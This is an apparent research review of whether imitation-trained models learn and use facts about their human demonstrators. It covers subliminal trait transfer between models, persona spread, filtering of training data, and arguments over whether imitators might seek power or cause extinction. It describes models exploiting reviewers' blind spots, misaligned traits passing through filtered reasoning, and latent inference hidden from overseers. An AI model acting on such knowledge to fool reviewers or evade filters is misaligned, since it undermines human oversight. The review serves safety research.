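A system encodes a fact about a demonstrator if someone could determine the fact by examining the system's internal state. It uses the fact if changing the part of its state that encodes the fact would change its predictions. It acts on the fact if it chooses an output for its effect on a person, for example by putting a weak step where a reviewer tends not to look. Imitation training rewards encoding and using such facts when they help prediction, but it rewards acting on them only if the demonstrators did so themselves, as a salesperson or a tutor might.

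### The incentive to infer who is acting

Suppose a developer removes the names from A's and B's solutions to quadratics but keeps each person's solutions together in one file. The best prediction of the next step is then a weighted sum over the people who might be acting:

$$p(x\mid h)=\sum_i p(i\mid h)\,p(x\mid i,h)$$

Here x is the next step, h is everything in the file so far, including the current problem, and i is a possible demonstrator. The first factor is the probability that person i wrote the file, and the second is the probability that this person would take step x.

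In the quadratics example, where A factors first 80 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the best prediction for factoring at the start of a file is 55 percent. If the first three solutions all begin with factoring, the probability that A wrote the file rises to about 95 percent, and the prediction for the fourth solution rises to 77 percent. If all three begin with the quadratic formula instead, the prediction falls to 31 percent. A model that ignores the author keeps predicting 55 percent. Its average surprise is 0.19 bits higher than that of a model that knows who is writing, which is exactly the information that one trace carries about its author.

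The model could make these predictions by counting how often the file has begun with factoring, without anything like a concept of a person. A richer representation helps when habits go together. If people who factor also tend to skip the final check, a model that has seen someone factor can predict that this person is likely to skip the check, even if it has not yet seen them do so.

The incentive disappears if A and B behave identically, because the second factor is then the same for both. It also disappears if the task fixes the behaviour, as when the file contains only the correct roots. The incentive can also be too weak to matter when A and B differ only slightly. If a strict procedure made both use factoring at almost the same rate, knowing the author would barely improve the prediction, and a small network would gain far more by getting better at algebra.

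But identical demonstrators can still pass on their habits. If everyone skips the final check 90 percent of the time, the weighted sum is 90 percent whoever is writing, so the model learns to skip the check without distinguishing between demonstrators. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) explains when an imitator can avoid its experts' mistakes. If the experts' errors are uncorrelated, a model that favours its most probable outputs can do better than any of them, because few experts make the same mistake at the same point. If they all make the same mistake there, it becomes the most probable output and the model repeats it.

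### Learning about a source without being told

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this incentive with invented languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). A program generated each text from one of 32 grammars, and a small language model learned to predict the next symbol. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the grammar from the model's internal state. Although the model had never seen grammar labels, the probes detected information about the grammar after as few as five symbols.

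Higuchi and colleagues trained other models on texts, half of which had labels describing the grammar. When they removed the labels, the models that had received detailed ones did worse at inferring the grammar from short prompts. Probes of these models were close to chance after five symbols. The fully labelled model also completed none of the five-symbol prompts grammatically, while the model trained without labels completed 81 percent. The gap mostly disappeared with longer prompts. Putting demonstrators' names on their work might therefore make a model slower to recognise them from a few lines, but this would probably help little with a text as long as a full reasoning trace. The names would also make each person's habits easier to learn.

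Knowing the source helps with real text too. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues labeled each document with its website for the first 90 percent of a model's training. The model matched the average test performance of one trained on 50 percent more data. Scrambled web addresses worked equally well, which suggests that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A website is a much broader category than a person, but knowing the author also helps predict a text. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a separate model on each author's works and correctly attributed every new text by choosing the author whose model predicted it best.

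### Chess players' skill

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained chess models for individual players on games already sorted by player. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, instead trained a single model on 16 million human games. The model received the moves as text, without ratings, and learned to predict the next character.

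A probe of the model's internal state classified the player with the white pieces as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. A probe of an untrained network with random weights was 69.3 percent accurate, so some of the information was easy to extract from the moves alone, but training made it much easier to extract.

Karvonen also tested whether the model used this information. Karvonen subtracted the model's average internal state in games by weak players from its average in games by strong players, then added the resulting "skill vector" to the model's state during play. This barely helped from the normal starting position. But when each game began with 20 random moves, the win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. One explanation is that the random moves had made the model predict the moves of a poor player. When games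 began normally, subtracting the vector reduced the win rate from 69.6 to 11.9 percent. Damage to the model could explain this drop, although more than 98 percent of the model's moves remained legal. It is a less plausible explanation for the improvement after random moves.

A model that predicts a weak player's mistakes may still encode the information needed to avoid them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves at a chosen rating. They selected positions where it predicted a serious mistake at the lowest ratings and the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96 percent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move, the share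 of best moves in the lowest band of ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

Maia-2 therefore contained most of what it needed to find the right move, even when it predicted that a weak player would miss it. This combination matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits, because a system that represents both the correct step and the error people tend to make there could exploit the difference. Maia-2 doesn't do this. It has no reviewer to deceive, and it received players' ratings as labels, so it didn't have to infer them.

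Outputs can also be a poor guide to what a model encodes about an author. Language models perform poorly and show bias when asked whether a person or an AI wrote a text. But *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, changes how models read out what they represent, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is missing.

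### Annotators and their examples

The most direct test on ordinary training data concerns annotators, the workers paid to write or label examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used three datasets of language questions in which a few annotators had written a large share of the examples. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer the questions with and without a code identifying each question's writer. They also trained it to recognise the five most productive annotators. They then tested it on questions by annotators whose work was absent from its training data, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size.

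| Dataset | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code | Recognition score for frequent annotators | Change in accuracy on groups of new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.8 for the most productive | 12 to 23 points lower |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.76 to 0.91 | From 10 points lower to 7 higher |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | Below 0.5 | From 5 points lower to 3 higher |

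The recognition score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of an annotator's examples that the model identifies with how often it is right when it names that annotator. The code improved accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance.

The recognition test shows that the text carries information about its author, but BERT had to be trained specifically to extract it. The test on new annotators is better evidence of what a model learns when it isn't trained to recognise people. On OpenBookQA, the model had evidently relied on patterns that did not carry over to other annotators. Those annotators might just have written harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran a further test with the most productive annotators. They moved 10 to 30 percent of one annotator's questions into the training set while keeping its size the same. Accuracy on that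 annotator's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not be expected if the questions were just difficult. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, by far the largest dataset.

These annotators wrote the questions, and the model learned to answer them correctly rather than to predict what the annotators would do, so the annotators were not quite demonstrators. The patterns could include favourite topics as well as habits of language.

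In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues came closer to imitation by training Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, to predict how a particular person had rated a text for qualities such as politeness or offensiveness. Their five datasets contained about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. Giving the model each person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat. Giving it an arbitrary code for each person instead improved them much more, and adding the personal details to the code made little further difference.

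The personal details helped mainly when no one else in the test had the same combination, so the model was apparently using them as another identifying code. Neither the details nor the code helped noticeably for people whose ratings the model had never seen. The model had learned the habits of particular individuals and very little about how people of a certain age or education tend to judge.

This is mildly reassuring if the people who review a system's work are not the people it learned from. What it knows about one mathematician's blind spots may be useless against another mathematician, unless both share them. Orlikowski and colleagues also gave the model no examples of a new person's ratings, and a system that could read a reviewer's earlier comments might work out much more about that reviewer.

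### Demonstrators who know something the learner cannot see

Demonstrators often act on information that isn't recorded. A mathematician may try a substitution because the problem looks like one in a textbook, but write down only the substitution. An imitator has a reason to infer this hidden information from what the person does. It can use the same weighted sum, taken over possible hidden facts instead of possible people.

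*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can go wrong. In its simplest example, a player repeatedly chooses one of five levers, only one of which is correct. The expert knows which lever is correct and nearly always pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it gets feedback, which is sometimes wrong, on whether the lever was correct.

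Suppose that the expert pulls the correct lever 95 percent of the time and each of the others 1.25 percent of the time, and that the signal is accurate 80 percent of the time. The learner starts by pulling a lever at random, and the signal says "wrong". If it treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, the odds that this lever is correct, compared with any particular other lever, are

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.2}{0.0125\times 0.8}=19$$

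The learner treats its own pull as such strong evidence of the expert's knowledge that it outweighs the negative signal. It will probably pull the same lever again and count that as more evidence. If it recognised that its own pull was not evidence, the odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, and it would try another lever.

Swamy and colleagues call this repetition of past actions latching. In one of their simulations, the learner was still repeating its first choice after 2,000 pulls, so it was right only a fifth of the time. The learners in this example calculated the weighted sum exactly, so neither a lack of data nor a badly trained network caused the latching. Latching was less common when the expert made more mistakes, because each action then revealed less.

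A similar problem appeared with a simulated running robot whose expert knew the target speed, while the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving an ordinary imitator the last five steps of history made it perform worse. DAgger, a method in which the expert supplies the right action for situations the learner itself has reached, showed no similar decline. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that a recent type of robot controller often has the opposite fault to latching and loses the connection between its successive actions. The paper proposes training the controller to predict its past actions as well. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) re-tested this method and found that some of the improvement came from a different design choice, freezing the part of the network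 that processes observations.

A system that writes its own mathematics could make the same mistake as the lever-puller. It might try a substitution by chance and then continue as though a mathematician had chosen it for a good reason. Correcting the system's own attempts should help, as it does in DAgger. But human corrections are a form of process feedback, so they would give the system more information about people. Asking demonstrators to write down their reasons would have a similar drawback.

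### Narrow training and the whole persona

A pretrained model already has information about many kinds of author, so the simple bound on leakage fails for it. Besides teaching a habit, a small set of demonstrations may shift the model towards a general type of author whose other traits the demonstrations never showed.

Researchers use "persona" to mean a pattern of behaviour that stays consistent across tasks. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a persona spreads when training covers only one subject. They trained five language models on answers that gave unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asked the models about other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. In separate runs, they trained models on excessively flattering answers to legal or medical questions. Another language model judged how often each trait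 appeared.

The rates inside and outside the training subject followed a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx \alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The p's are the shares of answers that show the trait, and Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches percentages near 0 and 100. The slope β describes how quickly the trait increases in another subject as it increases in the trained one. When training could change every layer, a single line for each pair of subjects fitted all five models reasonably well. For medicine and home repairs, the line explained 97 percent of the variation. In predictions for a model left out of the fit, the line typically explained 67 percent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 percent for flattery.

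Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, weakened the trait everywhere without changing the slope much. Training only the last three layers did more to limit the spread of unsafe advice. When the model was trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. But flattery spread almost completely in both cases. A model that flattered in half of its legal answers also flattered in roughly half of its answers on other subjects.

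These results make it plausible that a pretrained model could pick up a general trait, such as overconfidence, from mathematicians' work and show it outside mathematics. They don't show that the model represents a person, because a single internal feature for careless advice could produce the same pattern. The training answers were also chosen to display one trait strongly, whereas careful demonstrators would show many faint and conflicting ones. Mukherjee and colleagues mention a related case, subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from number sequences that another model generated.

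A developer might try to contain such a shift by training on demonstrations only under a special instruction, such as one that marks mathematical work. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests that this protection depends on the model's earlier training. Fine-tuning a model first on an unrelated task, with no special instruction, made the effects of later training under an instruction spread more widely. The model's internal representations of its persona with and without the instruction had also moved closer together.

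### Recovering the planner behind the decisions

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that human decisions come from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should learn something close to the planning process. It probably won't learn the process exactly. For example, the person might plan only a limited distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might not learn that limit. Without it, the model could seek power or resources as a means to its goal.

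Some evidence suggests that a network can learn to look ahead even when its only task is to choose the next move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a probe predicted the third move of the expected sequence from the chess program Leela's internal state with 92 percent accuracy. Leela learned from games against itself, though, so this doesn't show that imitating people has the same effect.

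Krueger was very uncertain how much the problem matters and gave several reasons it might not. The errors could be harmless, and designers could choose a type of model that is unlikely to plan. The human might also have information the model lacks, in which case the model's solution could look very different from the human's. In the lever example, for instance, the learner repeats an action instead of recovering the reasoning behind it.

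Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to Krueger's argument and five others that advanced imitators could cause human extinction. They mainly argue that no human has ever taken total control of humanity, and that very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that took control and accepted human extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes systems to imitate people well.

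They take Krueger's argument to depend on "achieve this goal optimally" being simpler to learn than "achieve this goal as a human would". They answer that a model has to account for all of its training data. People don't plan optimally, and even their most careful work looks nothing like that of a planner that would first take over the world to make sure of success. A model that imitated humans in most situations but planned optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. If a small change to the model would make it predict people better, training should find that change.

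This is a good answer to the idea that an imitator would become a perfect optimiser, but it is less convincing against Krueger's own example of a missing limit. Someone solving an equation takes the same steps whether they plan an hour or a century ahead, so a learner can't tell the two apart from records of algebra. No records show what people would do with far greater abilities than anyone has had, so the claim that seizing power would be a poor imitation relies partly on a guess about human nature.

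Another of Cohen and Hutter's arguments applies better to a system trained on mathematics. A planning component needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. To predict how a mathematician will solve an equation, it needs only the goal of solving it and the steps of algebra. The rest of the system then uses the resulting plan for prediction. Training does not require the component to treat the computer's real connections to the world as its available actions. So a system could encode how mathematicians plan, and use that to predict them, without pursuing any goal beyond the equation. The argument is less reassuring for a system that imitates executives or negotiators, because predicting them involves planning how to influence people, and the system's outputs may carry those plans out.

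The reply also applies only to systems trained purely by imitation. Developers of current language models usually add reinforcement learning and penalise the model for moving too far from the original imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and two colleagues warn that this penalty may fail to prevent bad behaviour when the reward differs even slightly from what the designers want. Rewarding the system for human approval would also give it an incentive to act on whatever it had learned about its demonstrators.

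## Whether hidden trait transfer between models extends to human teachers

A language model can pick up another model's preference for owls by training only on lists of numbers that the other model generated. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named the effect, and Nature published the work in April 2026. If human demonstrations worked the same way, a mathematician's traits could reach a system through steps of algebra that have no visible connection with those traits, and careful editing would not prevent it. But the known mechanism depends on a close match between the two models' weights (the adjustable numbers inside them), and a person has no such weights.

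### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues turn a copy of a model into a "teacher", either by instructing it to love owls or by fine-tuning it. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. The researchers discard every continuation that breaks a strict format, so that only numbers remain, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. They then ask the student about its favourite animal in many wordings.

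In the experiments with GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the same things 12 percent of the time. The control is necessary because fine-tuning on any numbers can change a model's answers about animals.

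Harmful traits also transferred. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, which gave malicious answers after training on insecure computer code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data, but the student still began giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another experiment, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This result is the closest to the case of human demonstrators, because the training data consisted of correct worked mathematics.

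In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the possibility that the filters had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell which trait they went with any better than chance. More convincing evidence against a filtering failure is that the numbers usually affected only models closely related to the teacher. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected students built on the same model but not those built on Qwen2.5, which comes from another company. If the numbers had contained an overlooked hint about owls, Qwen should have been able to pick it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same partly trained model.

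### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared weights matter. The argument is short if the student's training minimises squared error. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T, in the direction that most quickly reduces its error on some task of its own, such as expressing a love of owls. The teacher's outputs on any input x then change by about JΔ_T, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes.

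The student now trains to match the teacher's new outputs on x. Because it started from the same weights, the gap it has to close is just JΔ_T, and its own first step is

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two steps together shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

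A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's step did not change the teacher's outputs for x. Because the teacher's step pointed towards a lower error on the owl task, the student's step also lowers that error. This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, illustrates this. Its liking for owls is a, its tendency to write the digit 7 is 0.1a + b, and its tendency to write 3 is 0.1a − b. Owl training raises the teacher's a to 1, which raises both digit tendencies to 0.1. A student with the same wiring can match both digits only by raising its own a to 1, so it ends up liking owls as much as the teacher does. A student whose digit tendencies are instead −0.1a + b and −0.1a − b has to lower a to −1 to match the same digits, so it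 comes to dislike owls. The digits contain nothing about owls, and their effect on the student's liking for owls depends on its wiring.

The theorem covers only one small step from identical weights, and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

### Learning digits from noise

Small networks make it easier to study what happens over many training steps. Cloud and colleagues used one that classifies handwritten digits, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random starts in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs, with only random noise as input. It then classified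 real digits correctly 55 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent by chance, without having trained on any.

At 78 percent of the training steps, the change that improved the student's imitation also slightly improved its classification of digits. The overlap was tiny, since the two directions were almost at right angles. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. The whole effect had come from a small overlap that recurred across many steps. Similarly, a choice that a person makes only 51 percent of the time can be enough to identify them, given enough traces.

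The effect does not require identical starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student random weights in its hidden layers, and in other runs a different number of layers or a different architecture. The student could still learn digits from noise if it had enough extra outputs. However, its output layers, which turn the network's internal state into answers, had to match the teacher's. The layer for the extra outputs lets the student reconstruct the teacher's internal state, and the layer for the digits lets it read that state correctly. With a random digit layer, the student did no better than chance. Chauhan and Shah reached a compatible conclusion in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. The student's accuracy closely followed how similar its internal representations were to the teacher's (a correlation of 0.98),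 and the shared output layer served as a common reference for the two networks.

Brockers and colleagues tested only small image classifiers, but they expect the layer that turns a language model's internal state into words to play the same role. It is an open question whether this layer could let traits pass between model families with different vocabularies.

### The mechanism in language models

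Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that hidden trait transfer in two language models involves a steering vector, which works like Karvonen's skill vector for chess. The vector is the average difference that an instruction to love cats makes to a model's internal state, and adding it makes the model favour cats without the instruction. A student trained on numbers written by a teacher with this instruction acquired a closely aligned vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost no preference for cats.

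The vector for loving cats also changes which digits the model tends to write, an accident of how that model stores information. The student can predict the digits better by acquiring the vector, and the love of cats comes with it. In another model, the vector for the same trait has different accidental effects. Steering OLMo, an unrelated model, with its own versions of the trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same traits.

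The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on to the model, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one test, they trained a student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, placing Qwen's standard instruction at the top of every example. The student named wolves 50 percent of the time with that instruction in place and 13 percent without it, against a baseline of 9 percent. But the blog post *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* reports experiments suggesting that the right settings and more varied data matter more than the add-on's size. The small-network results also show that the effect doesn't always require low-rank training.

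Working habits can also pass between models, though often weakly. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* covers a teacher model's preference for a certain answer letter in multiple-choice tests. This is closer to a human demonstrator's habit than a preference for owls is. The preference transferred to the student in seven of eight models, with shifts ranging from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

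### Transfer between unrelated models

A person is at least as different from a language model as two unrelated models are from each other, so without an experiment on people, the most relevant evidence is transfer between unrelated models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the strongest recent comparison. The researchers had a Qwen model with a preference for cats write a million number sequences, then trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Some of that small increase might come from training on numbers in general. However, Schrodi and colleagues had also seen some transfer between Gemma and Qwen models, so transfer between unrelated models can't be ruled out.

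*Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* describes a test with five small models that shared a design but had different starting weights and saw their training data in different batches. A teacher steered towards entertainment topics chose between pairs of ordinary answers, and the students trained on its choices. Students with the teacher's starting weights had no clear advantage in picking up the trait. Two of the five models could both teach and learn the trait, and the others mostly could not. With one trait and five models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that transfer through choices between ordinary texts may depend less on shared starting weights than transfer through lists of numbers does.

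Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher's liking for a person or place could reach students from three other families through normal-looking text. They note, however, that the text still contained associations with that person or place. One commenter on the paper prefers to call this "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal" for effects that don't cross between models. The distinction is useful for human demonstrations because people's writing is full of associations that any capable reader might pick up.

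### Putting a person in the teacher's place

The theorem requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, but a mathematician and a language model have no common starting point. The weaker condition from the small networks also fails, because nothing in a person corresponds numerically to the model's output layer. Without a shared starting point, Δ_T has no meaning in the student's weights, and the derivation no longer yields the squared length that guaranteed movement towards the teacher.

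The owl experiment also relied on a teacher that differed from the student in almost nothing except its preference for owls, so any difference between the teacher's numbers and the student's own predictions was mostly due to that preference. A mathematician's solutions differ from a model's predictions for many reasons, including knowledge, notation and ordinary variation, and one personal trait would account for very little of the difference.

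A dataset also usually has many demonstrators. Chauhan and Shah found that when a student learned from several teachers at once, the teachers' hidden signals cancelled out, although each teacher's outputs contained a comparable amount of information about the digits. Something similar might happen to demonstrators' individual quirks, but not to habits they all share.

So the mechanism behind subliminal learning gives no reason to expect hidden transfer from people. But people's traits can still get into the model in more ordinary ways.

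### Traits that a pretrained model can recognise

One account of subliminal learning applies to data from any source. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, built it on an approximate regularity in language models, which lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, set out step by step. Let s be an instruction such as "you love owls", q a question and r a response. Then

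$$\log p(r\mid q,s)-\log p(r\mid q)\approx v_s\cdot\psi(q,r)$$

The left side is how much the instruction raises the log-probability of the response. On the right, v_s is a direction representing the trait, and ψ is a list of numbers describing the question and response. If many training examples are slightly aligned with v_s, their effects add up, and the model begins to behave as though it had received the instruction. Syla and Li assume that ψ is roughly the same in different models, which would allow some effects to transfer between them.

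This account could also apply to responses written by people. A person's solutions could point a model towards a trait if the model had learned in pretraining that people who write that way tend to have it. For example, people who write terse proofs might also tend to be impatient in other matters. The model would then be drawing on a real pattern among people, as it does when narrow training shifts its whole persona. Researchers could distinguish this from the owl effect by training unrelated models on the same human solutions. A trait that models associate with the writing because of pretraining should appear in all of them, whereas the owl effect should appear mostly in models related to the teacher model.

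Each example in preference data marks one of two responses as better. Aden-Ali and colleagues found subsets of real preference data that gave models new preferences or personas, and the effects held across different architectures. This shows that ordinary data contains many slight leanings. But they selected the examples to produce those effects, so their result doesn't show that one person's work would lean consistently enough to matter.

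### The one test with human raters

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on neutral text from people who share a trait and then looked for that trait in the model's unrelated answers. Earlier work with annotators found that models learn patterns specific to the people who wrote their training questions, but it tested the models on more questions of the same kind.

*Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, a small Stanford study, comes closest to testing this with human teachers. It used people's ratings of neutral conversations with chatbots, so models wrote the responses and people only chose between them. The researchers trained four copies of a small Qwen model, one each for the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, on about 600 choices by raters from that country. They then compared the models' answers to 2,556 survey questions with the opinions of people in each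 country.

The models did not take on their raters' opinions. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which would also be true of four identical models. The study reported slight differences in style, such as more colons from the American-trained model and more question marks from the British-trained one. Even these are doubtful, because only 3 of 22 features differed reliably and about one would by chance. A classifier told the two models' texts apart with 52.7 percent accuracy, but always guessing "American" would have scored 51.7 percent.

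This null result is weak evidence that human traits don't transfer. Six hundred choices between two responses carry at most 600 bits of information in total, far less than a single long reasoning trace might. The model was also tiny by current standards. Another account of the study, *Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback*, calls it "purely preliminary".

A better test might use the method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), which searches for the written instruction that would best explain a dataset if a model had followed it to produce the data. The search can recover a teacher's trait even from data that failed to change the student, which confirms that a dataset can contain information that a learner doesn't use. Running it on several mathematicians' solutions might show what a model could infer about each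 of them.

### Human work that a model rewrites

Shared weights become relevant again if a model processes the human data before the student is trained on it. For example, developers might ask a model to tidy mathematicians' solutions, translate them into standard notation or write more in the same style. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), GPT-4.1 nano was told to love a particular animal and then paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Another model checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. When the paraphraser had been told to love dolphins, a student built on the same model chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral paraphraser's output. The increase for eagles was 11 points, and the effects for three other animals were small or uncertain. Even when the original sentences insulted dolphins, the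 paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 points.

The trait in this experiment belonged to the model that paraphrased the sentences. Claude wrote the original sentences, so the study doesn't show whether a human writer's traits would survive paraphrasing. Paraphrasing a demonstrator's text could remove some of their habits but add traits of the paraphrasing model. Using an unrelated model should greatly reduce the transfer of the model's traits.

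IDA could combine the two kinds of transfer. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the human predictor H′ can pick up a person's habits through ordinary imitation before it helps generate training data for the main model, X. Unlike the person, H′ can be built from the same pretrained model as X. If it is, some of those habits might then pass to X through data that shows no sign of them. Training X only on final answers would leave less room for this. Nobody has tested this two-stage route, and each stage would probably lose some of the information.

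## Removing human information from data and from representations

Designers can try to limit the information a system has about its demonstrators by deleting it from the training data, removing it from the system's internal state, or changing what the system learns from unaltered data. Researchers developed these methods for other purposes, such as keeping knowledge of biological weapons out of models or stopping models from discriminating by race.

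### Filtering out one dangerous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a language model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

The filter used a list of telling terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model drew from 24,453 biology documents. Any training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. The strictest filter deleted every suspect document, about 8 percent of the main training set. A less strict filter used a small classifier to review the suspect documents in the last stage of training and kept about half of them. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

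The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to evaluate each possible answer separately instead of choosing from a list. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. Even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps, the models had not learned much of it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

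However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt. They answered questions well when it included the relevant paper's abstract. A system that knew nothing about people would have the same weakness. Mathematicians who checked and commented on its work would give it new information about people, which a filter on the training data would not remove.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing biology with false biology that Claude wrote. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology taught the models to spot which answers sounded right. The result is mildly discouraging for attempts to hide demonstrators' real habits by adding invented ones to the data.

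### Inferring what the filter removed

A filter can delete every statement of a fact and still leave evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to give the distances between familiar cities and "City 50337", a code for Paris. No document named the place, all the familiar cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained random errors. The researchers hid five cities in this way, with about 5,000 examples for each. When asked which city a code stood for, the trained models gave the right name 56 percent of the time. They could also answer questions about the country and its food. They did this without writing out any reasoning that an overseer could have read.

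Another of their experiments, closer to the problem of demonstrators' habits, trained models on individual tosses of biased coins, some of which landed heads 70 percent of the time and others 80 percent. Telling these two biases apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models weren't very accurate when asked for a coin's bias, but the probabilities they gave showed which coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. A coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time is statistically the same as a demonstrator who starts with factoring 80 percent of the time. No single solution reveals that rate, so a filter that reads one document at a time can't remove it.

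The cities and coins had code names, which may have helped the models connect the evidence about each one. Treutlein and colleagues therefore ran a test without names, in which each example came from one of two unnamed arithmetic functions. The models often failed to identify the pair, but still did better than the baseline. Removing demonstrators' names should similarly make this kind of inference harder without preventing it.

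Models can also sometimes infer the source of an example. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about several fictitious chatbots and then used them to infer which one had produced examples in its training data. GPT-4o did not manage this for every behaviour, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. A model can also learn to describe a habit it has practised but never seen described. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions an experiment in which models trained to choose risky options later called themselves risky.

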